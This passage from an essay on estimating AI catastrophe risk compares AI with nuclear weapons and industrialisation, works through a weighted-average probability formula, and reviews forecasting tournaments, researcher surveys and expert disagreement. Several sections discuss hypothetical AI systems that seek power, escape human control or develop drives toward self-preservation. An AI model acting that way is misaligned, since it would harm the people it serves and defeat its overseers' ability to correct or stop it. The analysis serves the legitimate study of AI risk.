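or about 1%, which is a hundred times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger. They warn that if many applications depend on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes what they consider the median outcome and leaves out military AI, and both limits matter for tail risk. They think people who worry about accidents should compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but never raced to build unsafe reactors, because the harm from an accident would fall mainly on the country that had it. This is a good argument about civilian accidents, but arsenals made the worst nuclear outcome more severe, and the essay doesn't cover the military uses of AI.

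### How quickly people have adopted AI

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Generative AI took two years to reach that level, while personal computers had reached only 20% three years after going on sale to the public. But most people used it rarely. It accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in each hour they worked with AI.

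In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens objects that the survey left out companies that build AI into their own software and probably missed the heaviest users. The post compares AI to smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread within years.

The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. In May the journalist Derek Thompson found little sign of upheaval in the American economy (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. Adoption has been much faster in software. By oliviahelens's account, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. By November the best agents could complete week-long software tasks.

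The claim of slow adoption held up reasonably well for the economy as a whole, at least until the spring of 2026, but not for software or AI research. These exceptions matter because the companies most likely to lose control of a very capable system can use it for their own research without waiting for customers to reorganise.

A small share of working hours can also amount to a great deal of use. The United States has about 160 million workers, so 0.5% of their hours is more than 25 million hours a week. The average share matters if a technology is dangerous only when most people rely on it, but if one careless company or one murderous group could cause a disaster, the risk depends on how quickly the least cautious users adopt it.

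Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point about deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to Thompson, they write that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. Their optimism about misuse rests instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms and viruses began to spread online, for example, companies improved their software, tested it automatically and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter tracking of dangerous materials.

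These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor call governments' efforts so far "underwhelming" and say schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Part of their case against expecting catastrophe therefore depends on defences they admit nobody has built yet.

### The tail of industrialisation

After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the Department of War declared the company a "supply chain risk". Some commentators argued that no government would let a private company control nuclear weapons, so none should let one control advanced AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied in March 2026, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, that AI is more like industrialisation, because it has thousands of uses whereas a nuclear bomb has one. Free societies banned or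 regulated particular dangerous uses of industrial technology without giving their governments the right to seize any factory, and Patel thinks they should do the same with AI.

Patel concedes that industrialisation also produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons. People who compare AI to electricity often leave this out, and it greatly changes what the comparison implies about tail risk. Industrialisation made larger catastrophes possible in several ways:

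- **New weapons from ordinary products.** The engines that powered cars and tractors also powered tanks and bombers. The process that German chemists developed to make fertiliser also supplied their country with explosives in the First World War.
- **More weapons from the same factories.** Ford, which had made its name with cheap cars, built thousands of B-24 bombers in the Second World War.
- **Side effects of normal use.** Nobody burned coal in order to warm the planet, but two centuries of burning fossil fuels have done so.
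- **The means to build something worse.** The Manhattan Project needed enormous amounts of electricity, advanced chemical engineering and precise manufacturing, so no pre-industrial country could have made a bomb at all.

A general-purpose technology can therefore produce dangers like nuclear weapons. The Trinity test came seventy years after the first industrial dynamos but only six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The industrial base took generations to build, which seems to support the view that such technologies take effect slowly, but once it existed, one discovery made a new kind of catastrophe possible within a few years. If AI speeds up research, as Nielsen expects, the search for such discoveries could become much shorter too.

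Industrialisation is not to blame for every death in the wars that followed it. On Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Second World War killed a much smaller share of humanity than the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period may have. Industrial weapons made killing faster, but before 1945 they had not produced a war that clearly killed a larger share of humanity than the worst pre-industrial wars. Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence that industrialisation raised the worst case. Industrial growth also paid for vaccines, clean water and famine relief, which have saved a great many lives. General-purpose technologies have a better average record than nuclear weapons, but their tail risk is at least as bad.

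Nobody could have described that tail in advance. A well-informed person in 1780 who listed everything steam engines might do would not have included the hydrogen bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers, and they give this as a reason not to look too far beyond the next stage of AI. That is sensible advice for planning job training, but the same unpredictability means that the comparison with industrialisation gives someone estimating tail risk no upper limit on the harm.

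Patel's remedy of banning particular uses has a mixed history. Governments agreed to ban the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925, ten years after the first large gas attacks. They never stopped the bombing of cities, and they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) finds that international controls have been weaker still for information technologies, including AI. Treaties cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only voluntary measures address cyberattacks, and no international agreement restricts automation, though armed forces have used it since the Second World War. Bombs and gas have visible physical effects, while the harm from software is harder to trace and feels less urgent to leaders. If AI belongs with electricity and the internet, governments may find it harder to control than nuclear weapons.

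### Arguments against the normal-technology view

Several critics think general-purpose technologies are the wrong reference class for AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the pace of change, and that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035. But slow adoption is evidence about institutions, and a slow transformation can still be unprecedented. Earlier technologies helped people act on their own ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. Experience with past tools would then be a poor guide to AI, much as centuries of experience with gunpowder were a poor guide to fission.

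Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect the usual patterns to hold unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. The disagreement is largely over whether AI's ability to act on its own is such evidence. Ding and Dafoe, who favour comparing AI to electricity, list autonomy among the ways the two differ.

After a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, he argued for years that a person working with a computer could beat the best computer alone. According to oliviahelens, this stopped being true in about 2013, when the human partner no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because computers win at it through speed, which matters less in most real work. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Oliviahelens counts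 these among the predictions that have already failed or soon will, and points out that AI also overtook people at predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed was not the obstacle. If most important work turns out like chess, people who supervise AI systems may be unable to judge what they are approving, which would make supervision, one of the ordinary defences, weaker than it looks.

Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also disputes giving some risks lower priority because they are "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor use that word for a risk that further research might show to be zero, such as the 2% chance in early 2025 that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale, in this category, and nuclear war outside it.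 The distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but until the research is done, a 2% chance of an impact is as serious as any other 2% chance of the same disaster. Astronomers could find out whether the asteroid would hit by watching it, but nobody knows of an equally decisive observation for AI.

Bhaskar Chakravorti defended the nuclear comparison in *Foreign Policy* on 26 March 2026, arguing that people should stop reflexively comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution or electrification and consider it alongside nuclear weapons. Chakravorti cited similar systemic risks, a similar need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions.

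Like most similarities between AI and nuclear technology, these are more useful for policy than for estimating death tolls. Only the systemic risks are relevant to the worst case. Market speculation even supports comparing AI to general-purpose technologies instead. Thompson notes that it is normal for such a technology to create a financial bubble, as railways did.

### Four questions for choosing a comparison

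| Question | Nuclear weapons | Electricity and industrialisation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does harm come from? | An order to launch, or a false alarm | Accidents, side effects and weapons made with the technology | Misuse and accidents; possibly loss of control |
| How fast does it arrive? | Minutes for the explosions, months or years for famine | Decades for climate change, hours for an air raid | Hours for a cyberattack, years for most economic effects |
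| Who can stop it? | A few leaders and officers | Regulators, courts, companies and voters | Developers, for models they still control; nobody can recall a published one |
| Can people recover? | From one bomb, yes; from a full-scale war, perhaps not | From most accidents, yes; from climate change, slowly | From the incidents so far, yes; from loss of control, perhaps not |

On the first question, AI looks more like electricity, since its harms are varied and many will begin with ordinary use. On the last, its worst outcomes look more like nuclear war. The answers to the middle two depend on the particular danger. Regulators had decades to make factories safer, for instance, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2026 that Congress can take several years to pass a law and that AI could be transformed in that time.

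Better models alone will not settle whether AI belongs with electricity or with nuclear weapons. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that people had moved towards their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, because the view does not depend on how good any one model is. By the same reasoning, an impressive model should not refute it. The harms AI causes would be better evidence. If AI causes many small accidents, and safety rules then make them rarer, as happened in meatpacking and aviation, that would favour grouping it with electricity. If a single capability let a small group kill on a vast scale, and no defence worked in time, AI would fit better with nuclear weapons, even if few people used that capability. This second kind of evidence might not appear until the catastrophe happens.

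Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies:

- Do simple trends still predict how well models perform?
- Do people still direct the improvement of AI systems?
- Do audits and incident reports reduce harm?
- Do chips, energy and data still limit progress?
- Can labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years?

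A "no" would point towards a break with the past. In 2026 the results are mixed, since chips still limit progress but AI is doing a growing share of AI research. The larger problem is that nuclear weapons would have passed most of these tests in 1960. Engineers could usually predict their yields, the bombs did not improve themselves, uranium was hard to enrich, and they barely affected the labour market. The tests can detect runaway progress, but they could miss a technology that develops predictably and makes it possible to kill billions.

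Makrehchi thinks people can use more than one comparison. The paper uses nuclear technology to think about irreversible risks, the Industrial Revolution for work and productivity, and the spread of computers, the internet and mobile phones for who uses AI and who controls it. It concludes that AI may have predictable median effects and still carry extreme tail risks. This conclusion fits the historical evidence better than either comparison alone, because the histories of electricity and the bomb are mostly relevant to different questions.

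Makrehchi's claim that societies have always absorbed such shocks is less convincing. Makrehchi's examples include the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between continents after 1492. Disease and conquest killed most of the Indigenous people of the Americas, and their societies did not absorb the shock in any sense they would have recognised.

People who use several comparisons can pick whichever one gives the answer they wanted. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines seven, including climate change, the human brain and aliens, and warns that relying on any single one leads to blind spots and overconfidence. But a longer list helps only if there is a reason to use each comparison for a particular question. Electricity is a good guide to how long companies take to reorganise because they face a similar task with AI. It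 doesn't help estimate how many people an engineered pathogen could kill, which depends on biology and public health rather than on how quickly companies adopt AI.

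## From the precedent to a probability

The nuclear precedent can inform an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, though it can't supply one by itself. A forecaster who is unsure whether AI will make the worst case worse, as the bomb did, can estimate the chance of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't, then average the two estimates, weighted by how likely each case seems. This simple calculation requires the forecaster to state each judgement as a number, which other people can dispute.

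### A weighted average

Let w be the probability that AI moves the worst case as the bomb did. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if it does, and b the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is

P = w × a + (1-w) × b

"Catastrophe" needs a fixed definition here, such as the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Even if AI leaves the worst case unchanged, b is not zero, because AI could still help start a nuclear war.

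Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10% and b is 0.1%. Then P is about 1.1% if w is 10%, and 5.05% if w is 50%. When w is 10%, the forecaster thinks AI probably won't change the worst case, yet more than nine-tenths of the total risk comes from the possibility that it will. The two possibilities would contribute equally only if w were about 1%.

| w | P if a is 1% | P if a is 10% | P if a is 50% |
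|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 5.05% | 25% |

The precedent shows that a forecaster can't set w to zero just because earlier technologies did not change the worst case. Laplace's rule gave 7.7% or 40%, depending on which technologies one counts. Using these as w gives a P of 0.86% or 4.1%.

We can learn much less about a from the precedent. With w at 10%, raising a from 1% to 50% makes P about 27 times larger, so two people who agree about the bomb could still disagree about AI by that factor. Published estimates also mix up a and P. Tegmark's 90%, for example, is conditional on someone building a superintelligence, so it is closer to a than to P.

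### Where agency, diffusion and suddenness fit in

Each difference between AI and nuclear weapons changes a particular input to the formula, though people usually cite these differences as reasons to accept or reject the whole analogy.

Agency mainly affects a, because it adds accidents and loss of control to the risk of deliberate misuse. It could also raise w if an AI system could do more damage than people can with existing technology.

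Diffusion raises a by adding holders, but leaves w alone.

A sudden speed-up in research can raise w by making a discovery as dangerous as fission more likely before 2100. It can also raise a by leaving less time to build defences.

| Assumption (b stays at 0.1%) | w | a | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| People can always switch AI systems off | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Dangerous models spread widely | 10% | 20% | 2.1% |
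| Faster research uncovers more dangers | 20% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Faster research also leaves defences behind | 20% | 20% | 4.1% |

The sizes of these changes are invented. The last row shows why it matters to keep the inputs separate, since doubling both makes P almost four times as large. That is justified if each change has its own reason, but someone who doubles both out of a general feeling that AI is moving fast has probably counted the same worry twice.

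### Possibility, probability and severity

Nuclear engineers have a more detailed way to estimate risk. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined those estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method is hard to apply to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Researchers have not agreed on the best way to model AI risk.

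Jackson and colleagues distinguish between a hazard, how likely it is to cause harm, and how bad the harm would be. The bomb is an existence proof, so it is relevant to whether a new hazard of this size is possible. The formula gives the probability of harm. The definition of catastrophe sets the severity, so changing it means estimating w, a and b again.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimates show how much the definition matters. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities:

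- that advanced, goal-directed AI systems become feasible by 2070 (65%);
- that people have strong incentives to build them (80%);
- that safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones (40%);
- that some of the unsafe ones seek power and do great damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth (65%).

The result is about 14%. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe by the same year was 5%. A trillion dollars of damage might not kill anyone, so neither figure can be used as the probability that a tenth of humanity dies.

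### Nuclear and AI forecasts side by side

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI. He defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but a war that killed billions would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen since the book because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

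The most careful comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead, and 80 experts. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuasive arguments. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The nuclear figures below come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the AI figures come from a companion post by Rose Hadshar and the institute.

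| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. So which technology is more dangerous depends on the severity of the outcome. In a population of 8 billion, a 4% chance of losing a tenth of people means 32 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance of losing everyone means about 30 million.

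The two groups were closest on nuclear catastrophe. On extinction, the experts' estimates were between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both technologies. The institute suggests the nuclear gap may come more from disagreement about nuclear winter than from disagreement about the chance of war. Only 13 nuclear experts answered, so their medians could easily have been different.

Eighty years of data have not settled the probability of nuclear catastrophe either. Most forecasters who looked for a base rate put it at zero, but others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two cases in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate tenfold or more. The Forecasting Research Institute also collected earlier estimates of nuclear extinction risk over roughly a century, which range from 0.005% to 1.58%, though they define the outcome differently.

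Someone who takes the nuclear analogy literally could use the nuclear catastrophe forecasts, 4% and 8%, as values for a. With w at 10% and b at 0.1%, P would then be between 0.5% and 0.9%. But no value of w could produce the AI experts' 12%, because a weighted average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged. To reach 12%, a forecaster has to believe AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe than nuclear weapons are, and nuclear weapons provide no evidence for that.

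It is hard to know which group to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. But nobody knows whether people with this skill are also more accurate about the year 2100, and the superforecasters' advantage in it came from predicting one another. Recruitment may have raised the experts' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays unusual attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Despite discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

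### Asking researchers and language models

Surveys reach more people than tournaments, but respondents spend much less time on their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those invited. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction. Two studies in 2026 reused the first version, and one of them added an assumption.

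| Respondents | Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Future AI advances | None | 10% | 10.2% |
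| 89 people at a Harvard book event, March 2026 | Future AI advances, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | 50% before, 70% after | 50.5% before, 56.9% after |

None of these questions measures the chance of mass death. People could lose control of their future permanently without anyone being killed, and a disaster that killed a billion people would not count if the rest recovered.

The researchers' answers are not fully consistent. Their median probability was higher for extinction caused by losing control of AI than for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the second includes the first. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording can change answers far more than this. In a separate study of college graduates, Karger and colleagues got answers almost a million times lower when they gave examples of unlikely events and asked for odds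 instead of percentages. The effect is probably smaller among people who are used to probabilities, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

A minority of very high answers raises the mean to 16.2% but hardly affects the median, which is 5%. The weighted-average formula gives the mean if one treats each respondent as equally likely to be right. A few very worried respondents have a large influence on the mean, but a forecaster who quotes only the median ignores how worried they are.

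Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked models from 33 developers the question the researchers had answered. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement does not amount to 241 separate pieces of evidence, because they learned from much of the same text, possibly including the survey itself. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of their explanations.

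More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether the models' answers reflect some knowledge of their own abilities, but the data can't show this. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control and almost none were deliberate misuse, the route that most resembles nuclear war.

The Harvard figures come from a self-selected audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who had come to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate was already ten times the researchers' before the talk. Afterwards, 60% of those who had known only a little about the subject gave a higher probability, but none of the ten self-described experts did, and two gave a lower one. The study is useful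 evidence about persuasion, but its 70% is not a forecast from a representative group.

### When forecasters underestimate AI

Most of these forecasts can't be checked for decades, but some forecasts of AI progress already can be. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94%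 by September.

Forecasters did better on some shorter-term predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right, although forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking benchmark by 20 percentage points.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist in 18% of American working hours, about four times the level at the time, and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Its main published forecasts cover what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, so they can't serve as a newer estimate of catastrophic risk.

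Superforecasters' record weakens any low estimate of AI risk that relies on powerful AI being far away. It doesn't show that they underestimated the danger too, because a catastrophe forecast also depends on whether people can control the systems, whether someone misuses them and how well defences work. Todd's scoring doesn't test any of those judgements, and faster progress could even improve some defences.

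A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the timing matters. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered had given a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. The median rose to 1% when the institute told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is loose because the follow-up question defined extinction less precisely, but it suggests that superforecasters who became certain of powerful AI would raise their estimate about fourfold and remain well below the experts. The tournament's most and least worried participants also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, so their dispute about extinction can't be mainly about the next few years of progress.

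### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how far they agreed with statements about AI, and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed we could switch off a system that misbehaved. Those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

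The clusters did not divide the experts by whether they cared about catastrophe. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can take a possibility seriously and still think that others exaggerate its probability.

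Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency to seek resources and self-preservation whatever the goal, or knew only the name. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. When Field gave the participants short passages about AI risk, their views barely changed. The survey had a response rate of about 10%, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the work.

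The "tool" and "agent" clusters disagree mostly about a. Suppose one expert from each cluster accepts the nuclear precedent and sets w at 10% and b at 0.1%. If the "tool" expert thinks people will nearly always keep control and puts a at 1%, P is 0.19%. If the "agent" expert puts a at 50%, P is 5.1%. More evidence about the bomb would do little to narrow their disagreement, but evidence about whether people can reliably correct and stop advanced AI systems might.
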